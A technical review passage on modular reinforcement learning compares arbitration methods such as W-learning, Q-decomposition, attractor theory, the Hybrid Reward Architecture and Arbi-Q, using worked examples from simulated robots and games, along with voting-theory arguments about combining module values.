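Humphrys's main test used the simulated house robot. People cross the house at random and leave dirt, and fires start at random and spread. The robot senses the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it can detect only smoke through walls. It has to approach people to tell family from strangers. At each step it moves in one of eight directions or stays still, and it has no memory of earlier steps.

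The methods based on strengths used eight modules. The table shows when each module received its reward and, for two of the methods, the reward sizes in the best combinations the genetic search found.

| Module | Condition for its reward | Own value | Negotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | The robot picks up dirt | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Plug | It arrives at the plug | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Open space | It loses sight of a wall | 0.41 | 0.54 |
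| Wall | A wall stays in the same direction | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Identification | It identifies a person | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stranger | A known stranger is visible | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Family | It is not in a family member's way | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Fire | It puts out a fire | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The Family module's reward rises most from the own-value column to the negotiated one, probably because it receives this reward at almost every step. With Humphrys's discount factor of 0.6, the module's expected total is up to 2.5 times its reward, even in an empty room. The own-value rule counts this total as strength, so a large reward would let the module dominate. When a module calculates a loss instead, the part of the total that doesn't depend on the robot's action cancels out.

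At each step, the overall score also lost 0.1 points if a stranger was out of sight, 0.1 if there was a fire and a further 0.5 if the fire was large. Humphrys tested the single learner over 20,000 steps in 30 randomly arranged houses, and gave the learned switch the same number of test runs.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded hierarchy | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each module sensing only part of the state | 13.446 |
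| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, strengths based on the full state | 14.871 |
| Own value | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

Negotiated W-learning was clearly ahead. Over about 40,000 steps, it needed an average of 2.3 rounds to reach a decision and never more than five, although the maximum possible with eight modules was nine.

The two learned versions of W-learning did worse than the own-value rule, which ignores losses. Humphrys attributes this partly to inaccurate strengths. In the first version, the Fire module sensed only smoke, so it had to use the same strength whether or not the Dirt module favored the same move. The second version used neural networks to estimate strengths for the full state, but it trained them with randomly chosen leaders, so each strength was an average loss over all possible leaders rather than the loss under the actual rival.

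He also suspects that the house offered too few useful detours. Most of the modules' goals involve moving towards or away from something. If a change of direction barely affects one module, it is usually because the two directions are similar, so the rival module gains little from the change. A world with more useful detours might favour W-learning more strongly.

One module's actions sometimes served another module's goal. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys found that, in the solution that scored 13.446, the Stranger module made the strongest claims once it had a known stranger in view. That module also moved the robot towards unidentified people. This helped the Identification module, so its strength was negative in seven of the eight directions in which an unidentified person could appear.

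The genetic search relied on the overall score, so these results do not show that modules can organise themselves well without an overall goal. The search also exposed the scoring mistake, which gave a full point for each arrival at the plug and so rewarded jumping in and out of it. The combination the search found averaged 29.590 points per 100 steps. Humphrys later reduced the reward for arriving to 0.1.

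The comparison with the learned switch is also uneven. The switch had only five modules, without the ones for open space, walls and identification, and nobody tuned their rewards by search. Tuning would not have changed the actions these five proposed, but the extra modules and the search may account for part of negotiated W-learning's lead. The comparison among the four methods based on strengths is fairer, because each had the same eight modules and its own search, but Humphrys gives only the best solution's score for each method, with no measure of how much it might vary.

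Humphrys concedes that no modular method could beat a learner trained on one overall reward if that learner could store a separate value for every combination of state and action, and had enough time to experience them all in a suitably predictable world. The house had too many combinations for a learner to meet these conditions.

### From single-mindedness to dithering

Humphrys arranges the methods on a scale of single-mindedness. The own-value rule is at one end, because the leading module selects the action without regard to the others. Methods that add up the values or losses of all the modules are at the other end. He expected these to dither, choosing actions that moderately satisfy most modules without finishing anything. W-learning is in the middle, because one module is usually in charge but another can take over when its loss becomes large enough. The robot can therefore make a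 short detour for a second drive.

Humphrys did not test any summing rule, so the dithering end of the scale is a prediction. Dulberg and colleagues later built a modular agent that added up Q-values, and it kept its four levels stable. But the agent's world contained no irreversible losses, which Humphrys considered a particular danger for summing.

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
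| A | 10 | 0 |
| Each of the six others | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 30 |

Summing selects action 2 because the six others, which gain only 2 each, together outweigh A. A values that action at 0, which suggests that it cannot soon recover what it loses. If the robot could return to the same state two steps later, for example, action 2 would be worth 3.6 to A with a discount factor of 0.6. Choosing action 2 may reduce the total in the long run, because A may never contribute to it again. Under W-learning, A would win because it would lose 10 from action 2, while each of the others would lose only 2 from action 1. Increasing A's rewards would also change the sum, but it would make A stronger in every other state too.

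The same protection for a single module can harm several others. In another of Humphrys's examples, four modules each value their own favourite action at 1. D's favourite is worth 0.99 to A and B but nothing to C, and all other values are 0. If negotiation starts with D, C takes the lead because it would lose 1. C's action then costs each of the other three modules 1, but none of these losses exceeds C's strength of 1, so C wins. Summing the values would have selected D's action, which satisfies three of the four modules almost completely.

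Humphrys argues that such cases should be rare, because a moment that is critical for one module is usually ordinary for the others. That seems plausible for dirt and strangers, but a single event such as a fire could be critical for several modules at once. The house robot experiment cannot settle the question, because a module that lost control there could almost always recover within a few steps.

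## Adding up what every module expects

Negotiated W-learning can only select an action that some module ranks first. Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars proposed in 2003, avoids this limit. Its arbiter adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and selects the action with the largest total. In the same year, Sprague and Ballard published GM-Sarsa, which Simpkins and Isbell describe as equivalent.

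The delivery robot's Q-values add up to 11 for delivering, 17 for recharging and 16 for waiting, so the robot recharges. From the same Q-values, the own-value rule selected delivering and negotiated W-learning selected waiting.

Recharging is the action the Recharge module rates highest, but summing can also select an action that no module rates highest. For example, the robot might take a quiet side corridor that is slightly slower but leads past the charger.

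| Module | Deliver | Recharge | Wait | Side corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Recharge | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Caution | 0 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 16 | 20 |

The side corridor has the highest total, although every module assigns a higher value to some other option. The totals are meaningful only if the modules' reward scales are comparable.

### Whose future behaviour the values describe

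A Q-value depends on what the robot does after the current action, and Q-learning builds in an optimistic assumption about this. It moves module i's estimate towards

rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)

which is correct only if the robot takes module i's favourite action b in the next state s′ and keeps following that module. Another learning method, Sarsa, replaces b with a′, the action that the arbiter actually selects in s′:

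rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Russell and Zimdars found that the system as a whole learns the best policy when its modules use Sarsa, but not when they use Q-learning.

The reason becomes clear when the Q-learning targets of all the modules are added together. If r is the sum of their rewards, the total is

r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(s′, b)

Here each module picks its own b before the values are added. But the robot can perform only one action at a time, so the correct target adds the values first and then picks one b for everyone:

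r + γ max Σ Qᵢ(s′, b)

Taking each module's maximum and then summing gives a target at least as high as summing first and then taking the maximum. The two targets are equal when one action is best for every module, and the gap grows as the modules disagree.

In the delivery robot's original table, the modules' highest values are 10, 6 and 8, which add up to 24, but no single action is worth more than 17 in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to this state therefore looks worth 21.6 when it is really worth 15.3. The robot would prefer it to an action that leads to a state where the same action is best for all three modules and worth 20 in total, because that looks worth only 18.

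### How a robot gets stuck between two goals

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this error can stop a system from doing anything. In its simplest example, the system can achieve module A's goal, achieve module B's goal or stay put. Achieving either goal ends the task. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

1. Achieving A's goal is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, a total of 1. The same is true of B's goal with the modules swapped.
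2. If the system stays put, A's value assumes that the system will achieve A's goal at the next step, which is worth 0.9.
3. B's value assumes that the system will achieve B's goal at the next step, which is also worth 0.9.
4. Staying put therefore has a total of 1.8, so the arbiter selects it.

At the next step nothing has changed, so the system stays put again, and it never collects any reward. More training does not help, because each time the system stays, A receives a reward of 0 and updates its estimate towards 0 + 0.9 × 1, which is the value it already had.

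Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor and compare it with Buridan's ass, a hypothetical donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose. The problem arises even without a tie between the goals, and random choices would not solve it. If B's goal were worth only 0.8, staying put would still have a total of 1.62. The system acts only when one goal is worth more than the discounted sum of both. With goals worth 10 and 1, for example, staying put is worth 9.9, so the system achieves the larger goal.

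An attractor can also be a group of states. The system may then keep moving among them without ever finishing a goal, which would look like dithering.

Navigation produces attractors easily, because a step towards one target is often a step away from others. In another example, an agent stands beside a wall, with a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking into the wall has a total value of 2.43 and moving towards any fruit has about 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. It would move towards a fruit if the discount factor were below 0.5.

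Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount factor of at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, prevents attractors if the outcome of every action is certain, every action can be undone and no reward is negative. With four directions of movement, the limit is one third. At that limit, a reward at the fifth step counts for about 1 per cent of its full value, so the agent is very short-sighted. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent had a discount factor of 0.5, so its success is only weak evidence that summing works when modules must plan far ahead.

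Attractors also cannot occur if no module ever assigns an action a lower value than losing a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition, since work on one job need not undo progress on another. This guarantees that the system keeps making progress, but not that it finds the best schedule.

### Three assumptions about what happens next

Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions about later actions that can be used to compute a module's values. In *egocentric* planning, every later action follows the module's own policy. In *agnostic* planning, later actions are random. In *empathic* planning, they follow the arbiter's policy. The choice of assumption changes the value of staying put in the two-goal example.

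| Later actions follow | Total for staying put | Total for achieving a goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each module's own policy | 1.8 | 1 | The system never acts |
| A random policy | 0.86 | 1 | It achieves a goal |
| The arbiter's policy | 0.9 | 1 | It achieves a goal |

The random policy avoids attractors because all modules evaluate the same future behaviour. Averaging over actions and then adding over modules gives the same result as adding first, so the order introduces no error. However, the values describe a robot that moves at random, which makes dangerous places look much worse than they are. Suppose a robot must take five steps along a ledge, and one of its four possible moves at each step would take it over the edge. A robot moving at random would survive only about 24 per cent of the time, so the Caution module would give the ledge a low value even if the robot could cross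 it safely every time.

Values computed under the arbiter's policy are based on what the robot will actually do. Laroche and colleagues prove that using these values leads to the best policy for the total reward. The proof below leaves out the averages over chance events.

1. Each module's value satisfies Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the arbiter's choice in s′.
2. Adding these equations over all modules gives Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where Q and r are the totals.
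3. The arbiter always selects the action with the highest total, so Q(s′, a′) = max Q(s′, b).
4. The totals therefore satisfy Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, b). This is the equation for the optimal values of a single learner with reward r, and it has only one solution.

The proof requires every module to receive the full state. A module that lacks part of it cannot predict what the arbiter will do. In the simulated rabbit's world, for example, the food module has no information about the wolf, so it cannot predict that the arbiter is about to make the rabbit flee. Giving it the wolf's position would restore the guarantee, but the module would then have as many states as a single learner. Russell and Zimdars report that modules can use much smaller sets of states and actions in some cases, but Laroche and colleagues have no general guarantee for such modules.

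Learning under the arbiter's policy also makes the modules less independent. If Caution gains influence, the robot delivers fewer parcels, and Delivery's values have to fall even though its own reward and the building are unchanged. Adding or removing a module can make all the others' values out of date. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) argues that one module's value has no specific meaning until the arbiter adds it to the rest, but *SLAC* (2025), which describes a method for training real robots, interprets each value as the expected total of one type of reward. That interpretation is reasonable once the arbiter's policy has settled, but the value does not show what the module could achieve by itself.

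### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues tested the three assumptions in a maze game called Pac-Boy. The maze has 76 positions, and at the start of each game, 75 of them each have a 50% chance of containing a fruit. Two ghosts move at random. The player gains 1 point for eating a fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. A game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps.

The full game has about 10²⁸ states. The modular systems had a module for each possible fruit and a module for each ghost. Each fruit module received only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there, and each ghost module received the positions of the player and that ghost. About 40 modules were active at the start of an average game. The researchers trained each system for a million steps, testing it on 80 games every 20,000 steps. A perfect player would average at most 37.5 points, while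 random moves average about −80.

| System | Discount factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Own policy | 0.9 | Barely better than a simple single learner |
| Own policy | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random policy | 0.9 | Better than a deep Q-network, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Arbiter's policy | 0.9 | Near-optimal, with some difficulty eating the last fruits |

With the own-policy assumption and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, then avoided the ghost perfectly. This behaviour is the attractor from the theory, and it ruined the system's score.

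Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 solved the problem. The system then learned slightly faster than the one using the arbiter's policy and tended to finish games about 20 steps sooner. Going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so short-sightedness did little harm. The own-policy assumption is also nearly correct when a ghost is close, because the values in the ghost's module then differ so much between actions that the module effectively controls the player.

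The advantage disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit at the tenth step is worth about 0.0003, which even slight noise can hide. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth about 0.39. The system using the arbiter's policy did better than the own-policy system even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

The fruit modules did not receive the full state, so the proof did not cover them. They had to estimate the arbiter's choices from limited information. Laroche and colleagues still found no case in which learning failed to settle, and the system was close to optimal after 200,000 steps. This is encouraging, but a maze with many similar fruits and few serious conflicts is a fairly easy test.

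Another experiment helps explain why designers might still choose the own-policy assumption. The researchers trained neural networks on 1,000 examples to predict the values of states on a five-by-five grid with five fruits. The correct values would have led to much better play if the networks had learned them perfectly, but the networks learned the own-policy values more easily and played better with them, except when the discount factor was close to 1. An inaccurate target can therefore be more useful than a correct one that is too hard to learn from the available data.

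### Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known result for summed values comes from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own value function, and the arbiter adds up their values for each move. The system uses the random-policy assumption, but a pellet's value still rises as the player approaches it, because even a random walker is more likely to reach it from nearby.

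| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best score previously reported for a program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, a single learner, with similar preprocessing | 2,423 | 589 |

These scores were far ahead of other programs in 2017, but the designers also gave the architecture much more help. They extracted the position of each object from the screen, supplied a separate reward for each object and added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost. Preprocessing barely changed A3C's score, so the division into simple problems probably contributed more to the lead. The system learned nearly 1,800 value functions with about 1,000 states each, while the preprocessed game has around 10⁷⁷ states.

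An early version that simply added the modules' values improved to about 10,000 points and then got worse. As it learned more about the ghosts, their negative values outweighed the value of the few pellets that remained, and the player had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that earned points so that it ranged from 0 to 1, and by reducing the ghost penalty to 10. The pellets kept their influence even when only a few were left.

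A later version reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. It added a module that recorded any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life. When the same level came up again, this module gave the recorded moves such high values that the arbiter always selected them. This score depended on the game being predictable enough for the same moves to work again, so it is not evidence that summing resolves conflicts well. It does show that one module can easily control the sum by sending large enough numbers.

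### Later work on separate values

Several later systems still use the arbiter's policy to update their modules. In *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (Carvalho, Filos and colleagues, 2023), each module predicts how much of some feature the agent will encounter, and task weights convert these predictions into values. During training, every module's update uses the next action with the highest combined value. The modules also learn which features to predict, so the designer need not specify them.

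Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, combine summing with strict priorities. A higher-priority module assigns 0 to every action whose value is within a set tolerance of the best action's value, and minus infinity to the rest. Lower-priority modules then affect only the choice among the remaining actions.

Suppose the delivery robot's order of priority is Caution, Recharge, Delivery, with tolerances of 4 for Caution and 1 for Recharge. Delivering is ruled out because it would mean a loss of 8 for Caution, but recharging is allowed because the loss would be 4. Recharging and waiting are both within Recharge's tolerance, and Delivery has a higher value for recharging than for waiting. The robot therefore recharges, whereas a plain priority list with Caution first made it wait. A tolerance of 3 for Caution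 would rule out recharging too. Each tolerance is in the module's own units, so the modules need no common scale, but the designer has to decide how large a loss to allow for each one. In tests on simulated robots, the method respected the priorities, while the methods it was compared with traded them off.

Other researchers accept that adding separately trained values may give the wrong total. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats their combination as a rough, easily computed approximation to improve on. In *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom* (2020), Kropotov applied Q-decomposition to a simplified version of the shooting game Doom. His agent played reasonably well but not perfectly, and he suggests that some of its modules may have been too simple for their tasks.

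Separate values can also help people understand a system. The robot in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) selects the action with the highest total, and the individual values show which rewards led to that choice. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use separate values to find out why an agent fails to learn. *SLAC* makes learning on real robots easier by letting each value depend only on the parts of an action that affect its reward.

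All these methods need either a reward that someone has already divided into parts or a way to learn the division. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) divides the values without assuming a known division of the reward, so its components need not correspond to drives such as delivering or recharging.

What a module for avoiding harm should assume about later actions remains an open question. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MaxPain, an earlier method that keeps rewards and punishments separate and uses a minimum instead of a maximum when it learns about punishments. A punishment module's values are then calculated as if the worst available action will follow, so danger lowers the values of earlier states more than it does in the Hybrid Reward Architecture. For the robot on the ledge, this would be even more pessimistic than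 assuming a random walk, because a single possible misstep would be enough for the module to predict a fall.

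## Why no combining rule is neutral, and giving the arbiter its own goal

Summing Q-values gives a sensible answer only if the modules' reward scales match. Suppose a programmer doubles every reward in the delivery robot's Caution module. Caution's values for delivering, recharging and waiting then double from 0, 4 and 8 to 0, 8 and 16. Caution still ranks the actions in the same order, and a robot controlled by Caution alone would behave as before. But the summed values change from 11, 17 and 16 to 11, 21 and 24, so the robot now waits instead of recharging.

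### When the numbers come from different authors

When one team writes all the modules, it can choose their reward sizes together. Simpkins and Isbell point out that every application of modular reinforcement learning before theirs came from such a team. They wanted programmers to reuse each other's modules without changes, as they reuse other software. Under a summing rule, a borrowed module whose rewards are several times larger than the others' will control the agent almost all the time.

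*Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) works through an example in which the wolf is just to the simulated rabbit's right and the food is just beyond the wolf.

| Value | Move right, towards the food | Move left, away from the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Total if the food module's rewards are ten times larger | 7.6 | 7.15 |

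The rabbit first moves left, to safety. With the larger food rewards it moves right and the wolf catches it, although neither module's preferences have changed. Any factor above 7.5 has the same effect. (The thesis gives 0.72 where its formula gives 0.62, but with the original rewards the rabbit moves left either way.)

A rule that measures how strongly each module prefers its favourite still depends on the scale of the rewards. Simpkins describes a rule by Zhang, Song and Ballard that follows the module whose Q-values have the largest standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. In the delivery robot's original table, the standard deviation is about 2.9 for Delivery, 2.2 for Recharge and 3.3 for Caution, so the robot waits. If Recharge's rewards double, its standard deviation rises to 4.3 and the robot recharges.

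The arbiter could instead rescale each module's values so that its worst action counts as 0 and its best as 1. Doubling a module's rewards would then change nothing, but every module would have the same influence at every step. A caution module would count as much in an empty corridor, where its values might differ by a hundredth of a point between actions, as in front of a crowd.

Rescaling also lets an option the robot never takes affect its choice. Suppose the robot can abandon its parcel, and that doing so has a value of −10 to Delivery, 3 to Recharge and 2 to Caution.

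| Rescaled totals | Deliver | Recharge | Wait | Abandon parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 1.00 | 2.07 | 1.80 | – |
| Four actions | 1.00 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 0.65 |

Abandoning the parcel is so bad for Delivery that the difference between recharging and waiting is small by comparison. Delivery therefore has less influence on the choice between recharging and waiting, and the robot waits.

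### Five conditions

In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) argued that no cleverer rule would remove such problems. They treated the agent's modules as a society that votes on what to do, and applied a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the 1950s. Simpkins and Isbell restate the argument as five conditions and cite the economist Kevin Roberts, who extended Arrow's approach from rankings to numerical values.

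- *Universality*: the rule works for any set of modules.
- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers the same action, the arbiter selects it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

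A majority vote can meet all five when there are only two actions, but according to the argument, no rule can when there are three or more. The table applies some familiar rules to the delivery robot's original three actions.

| Rule | Original choice | Choice after doubling Caution's values | Condition the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, Caution first | Wait | Wait | Non-dictatorship |
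| Largest own value | Deliver | Wait | Scale invariance |
| Negotiated W-learning | Wait | Wait | Scale invariance |
| Sum of Q-values | Recharge | Wait | Scale invariance |
| Sum of rescaled values | Recharge | Recharge | Independence |
| Majority vote on each pair of actions | Recharge | Recharge | Universality |

Negotiated W-learning passes this test, but doubling Recharge's values would change its choice. Majority voting produces no winner for some sets of rankings. Suppose the charger is on the far side of the crowd, so that Caution ranks delivering above recharging. Delivery and Caution then prefer delivering to recharging, Delivery and Recharge prefer recharging to waiting, and Recharge and Caution prefer waiting to delivering. Each action loses to another by two votes to one.

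The conflict between the conditions comes from how little information they let the arbiter use.

1. Independence means that the arbiter must choose between recharging and waiting from the modules' values for those two actions alone.
2. Caution's values for them are 4 and 8. Another programmer might have chosen a different unit and zero point and written the same preference as 0 and 1, or as 0 and 1,000.
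3. If the choice must be the same in all these cases, the arbiter can use only the fact that Caution ranks waiting higher.
4. The same applies to every module and every pair of actions, so the arbiter has only rankings, and Arrow's original theorem applies.

The second step changes the zero point as well as the unit, which goes beyond scale invariance as Simpkins and Isbell define it. The difference matters if the arbiter multiplies the modules' values instead of adding them, which it can do when no value is negative. The products are 0 for delivering, 168 for recharging and 120 for waiting. Doubling Caution's values doubles every product, so the robot still recharges. But adding 5 to each of Delivery's values makes the products 0, 288 and 320, so the robot waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra reward of 0.5 at every step would add that 5 without changing what Delivery prefers.

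### What a common scale requires

The argument is strongest when nobody can compare one module's values with another's. This is a natural assumption in elections, because nobody can measure one voter's satisfaction in another voter's units. A robot's designer is better able to make such comparisons, because the designer can write the modules' rewards.

Suppose the designer decides that a collision is as bad as 20 late parcels, and writes both rewards in the same unit. Doubling Caution's rewards would then make a collision as bad as 40 late parcels, so the robot's behaviour ought to change. The designer therefore has no reason to require scale invariance, and summing meets the other four conditions, provided the modules report their true values.

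But the designer has to choose the number 20. Records of past deliveries can show how often collisions happen and what repairs cost, but not how much a visitor's bruised ankle matters compared with a late parcel. That is a value judgement, and summing builds it into the sizes of the rewards. When Humphrys's genetic search set the reward sizes, and when the Hybrid Reward Architecture paper reduced the ghost penalty, the trade-off between modules came from a judgement about the system's overall performance, which no single module could supply.

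The argument still applies fully when a designer combines modules whose rewards are unknown or have no agreed unit. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that always give the same answer to the same inputs, so an arbiter could avoid favouring any module by choosing randomly, with equal chances, which one controls the robot at each step. But the robot might then turn around halfway to the charger just because the draw went to Delivery, which is the dithering that designers want to prevent.

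### An arbiter that learns which module to use

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship. In their design, a special module called the "benevolent dictator" selects the agent's action, and the designer explicitly states the trade-offs between the other modules. They did not specify an algorithm for it.

*Scaling up Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Lin, 1993) describes an earlier learned switch. A simulated mobile robot first learned elementary skills, then learned to coordinate them for a harder problem without relearning their details. The learned switch in Humphrys's house robot used the same approach. Lin's skills served one larger task, much as following a wall and passing through a door can both help a robot reach its charger. A switch between competing drives also needs a reward that reflects how much each drive matters.

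In Arbi-Q, Simpkins and Isbell give the arbiter its own reward. The arbiter is a reinforcement learner whose actions are the modules. It learns Q-values of the form Q(s, m), the arbiter's own expected total future reward from giving control to module m in state s.

1. The arbiter usually selects the module with the highest Q(s, m). During training it sometimes selects one at random.
2. The selected module chooses an action from its own Q-values, based on the part of the state it uses. This choice is also occasionally random during training.
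3. The agent performs the action. The arbiter and every module receive their own rewards.
4. The arbiter selects module m′ for the new state s′, and moves Q(s, m) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, m′), where r is the arbiter's reward.
5. Every module updates its own Q-value for the action that the agent performed, whether or not it had control.

The designer can also train the modules beforehand and keep them fixed while the arbiter learns. In either case, the arbiter never uses the modules' Q-values. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten doesn't change its highest-valued action, so it doesn't change what happens when the arbiter selects that module.

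When the rabbit is beside the wolf, the arbiter's reward is 0 if the wolf catches the rabbit, 1 if the rabbit finds food and 0.5 for any other step. Simpkins calculates that using the food module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, because the wolf catches the rabbit at the next step. Using the wolf module is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 over the same two steps. The arbiter therefore selects the wolf module, however large the food module's rewards are.

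Simpkins and Isbell write that once they relax non-dictatorship, the other conditions hold by Arrow's theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. It rules out meeting all five conditions at once, and a rule that breaks one can break others too. Arbi-Q does meet scale invariance. After training it also meets unanimity, because every action it selects is the top-ranked action of some module.

But Arbi-Q can break independence. Suppose the arbiter usually lets Delivery take the parcel down the main corridor. Then a faster but riskier route opens, and Delivery rates it highest. If the arbiter has learned that the risky route leads to collisions, it may let the robot recharge instead. It cannot choose the main corridor, because no module proposes that route any more.

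For the same reason, Arbi-Q cannot choose the side corridor that summing selected, which suited all three modules but was not the best option for any of them. Simpkins and Isbell list this among Arbi-Q's limitations and suggest investigating mixed approaches.

### The rabbit and the wolf

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with Sprague and Ballard's summing method on the five-by-five grid. The food module received a reward of 1 for finding food and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module received −1 when the wolf caught the rabbit and 0.1 for every other step. After a capture, the rabbit reappeared somewhere else, and new food appeared whenever the rabbit ate.

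To simulate a module written by another author, the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. They paused learning at regular intervals and measured the average score per step over 1,000 test episodes. With the original rewards, both methods reached similar scores. With the larger wolf rewards, summing settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Arbi-Q also learned equally well when the modules and the arbiter used Q-learning instead of Sarsa, whereas summing requires modules that learn from the arbiter's actual choices.

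The comparison favours Arbi-Q because the arbiter's reward was the same score used to judge both methods, while the summing system received no information about that score. Dividing the wolf module's values by ten would have restored the summing system's performance, and a simple search guided by the score could have found that correction. Arbi-Q's resistance to larger rewards also follows directly from its design. The experiment adds evidence that an arbiter can learn a good division of control in a small world with two modules, but larger problems would be a harder test.

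An arbiter that uses the full state also cancels much of the reduction in Q-values that modules provide. The rabbit's world has 15,625 states and four actions, so a single learner needs 62,500 Q-values. The two modules together need only 5,000, and summing their Q-values requires no more. An Arbi-Q arbiter that uses every state needs another 31,250. The total of 36,250 is still smaller than for a single learner, and Simpkins and Isbell say that the arbiter can need fewer if its reward depends on only part of the state. They also warn that the method may not suit problems with about as many modules as actions.

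### The problem of stating the goal moves to the arbiter

Someone still has to write the arbiter's reward, and Simpkins and Isbell admit that the right one is not obvious. They recommend considering why each module matters (the rabbit eats food and avoids the wolf to live longer) or thinking of the reward as the score in a video game.

Their own reward shows how easily a designer can introduce an odd trade-off. The rabbit receives 0.5 on an ordinary step, 0.5 less when it is caught and 0.5 more when it eats. Without discounting, a rabbit that eats once and is caught once receives the same total as one that spends both steps safe and hungry. This may be reasonable in a game where the rabbit always comes back, but it would be a poor goal for an animal that can die only once. Adding an enormous penalty for capture to the wolf module would not correct it, because the arbiter does not use the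 size of that penalty.

The arbiter's reward therefore determines how much each drive counts. Suppose the delivery robot's arbiter receives a reward of 1 for every parcel delivered and no penalty for collisions. It will use the Caution module when slowing down helps more parcels arrive, for example because a collision would damage the robot. If bumping into people makes deliveries faster, it will learn to ignore Caution. Caution still has its own drive, but that drive affects the robot's behavior only when it helps deliveries.

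Giving the arbiter its own goal removes one of the main attractions of the modular design, that nobody would have to write a complete goal. A designer who can write one might train a single learner on it instead. Modules can still make learning faster, and other systems can reuse them. Restricting the arbiter to actions that some module favours may also prevent it from earning its reward in some of the stranger ways. But if the modules propose every useful action, an error in the arbiter's reward can do as much damage as the same error in a single learner's reward.

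An explicit goal has the advantage that a designer can read the arbiter's reward, question how it trades parcels against collisions, and change that trade-off in one place. With summing, the trade-off depends on the reward functions of all the modules, so a programmer who edits one of them for an unrelated reason may change the trade-off without noticing.

### Recent learned arbiters

The arbiter in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, called a selector, also learns from one overall reward. Besides the modules for rules, skills and past episodes, the system has one that learns from scratch on the selector's reward, in case the existing knowledge is not enough. The system can therefore discover actions that none of the other modules would propose, which Arbi-Q cannot do with a fixed set of modules.

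The table compares two versions of the selector. One averages the modules' action probabilities, and the other gives control to a single module at each step, as Arbi-Q does. Each figure is the average reward over ten training runs, where 0.9 is close to the best possible. The last column shows results for an ordinary learner without the additional knowledge.

| Task | Weighted average | One module at a time | Ordinary learner |
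|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, small room | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Locked door, larger room | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| One lava crossing | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Two lava crossings | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Empty room | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Averaging did far better in the larger locked room and with two lava crossings, although its results with the lava crossings varied widely between runs. The paper attributes the single-module version's failures partly to its inability to combine modules and partly to a setting that controls how randomly it samples them. These failures may not carry over to Arbi-Q, which learns differently, but they suggest that giving one module complete control can make training harder.

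The researchers then added modules that had no preference between actions. In the task with one lava crossing, adding five of these left the averaging selector's reward at 0.90 but reduced the single-module version's from 0.86 to 0.01. In the larger locked room, the averaging selector's reward also fell, from 0.94 to 0.57 with three such modules, and was 0.70 with five. A learned arbiter can therefore cope with modules on different reward scales but still struggle to learn which modules are useful.

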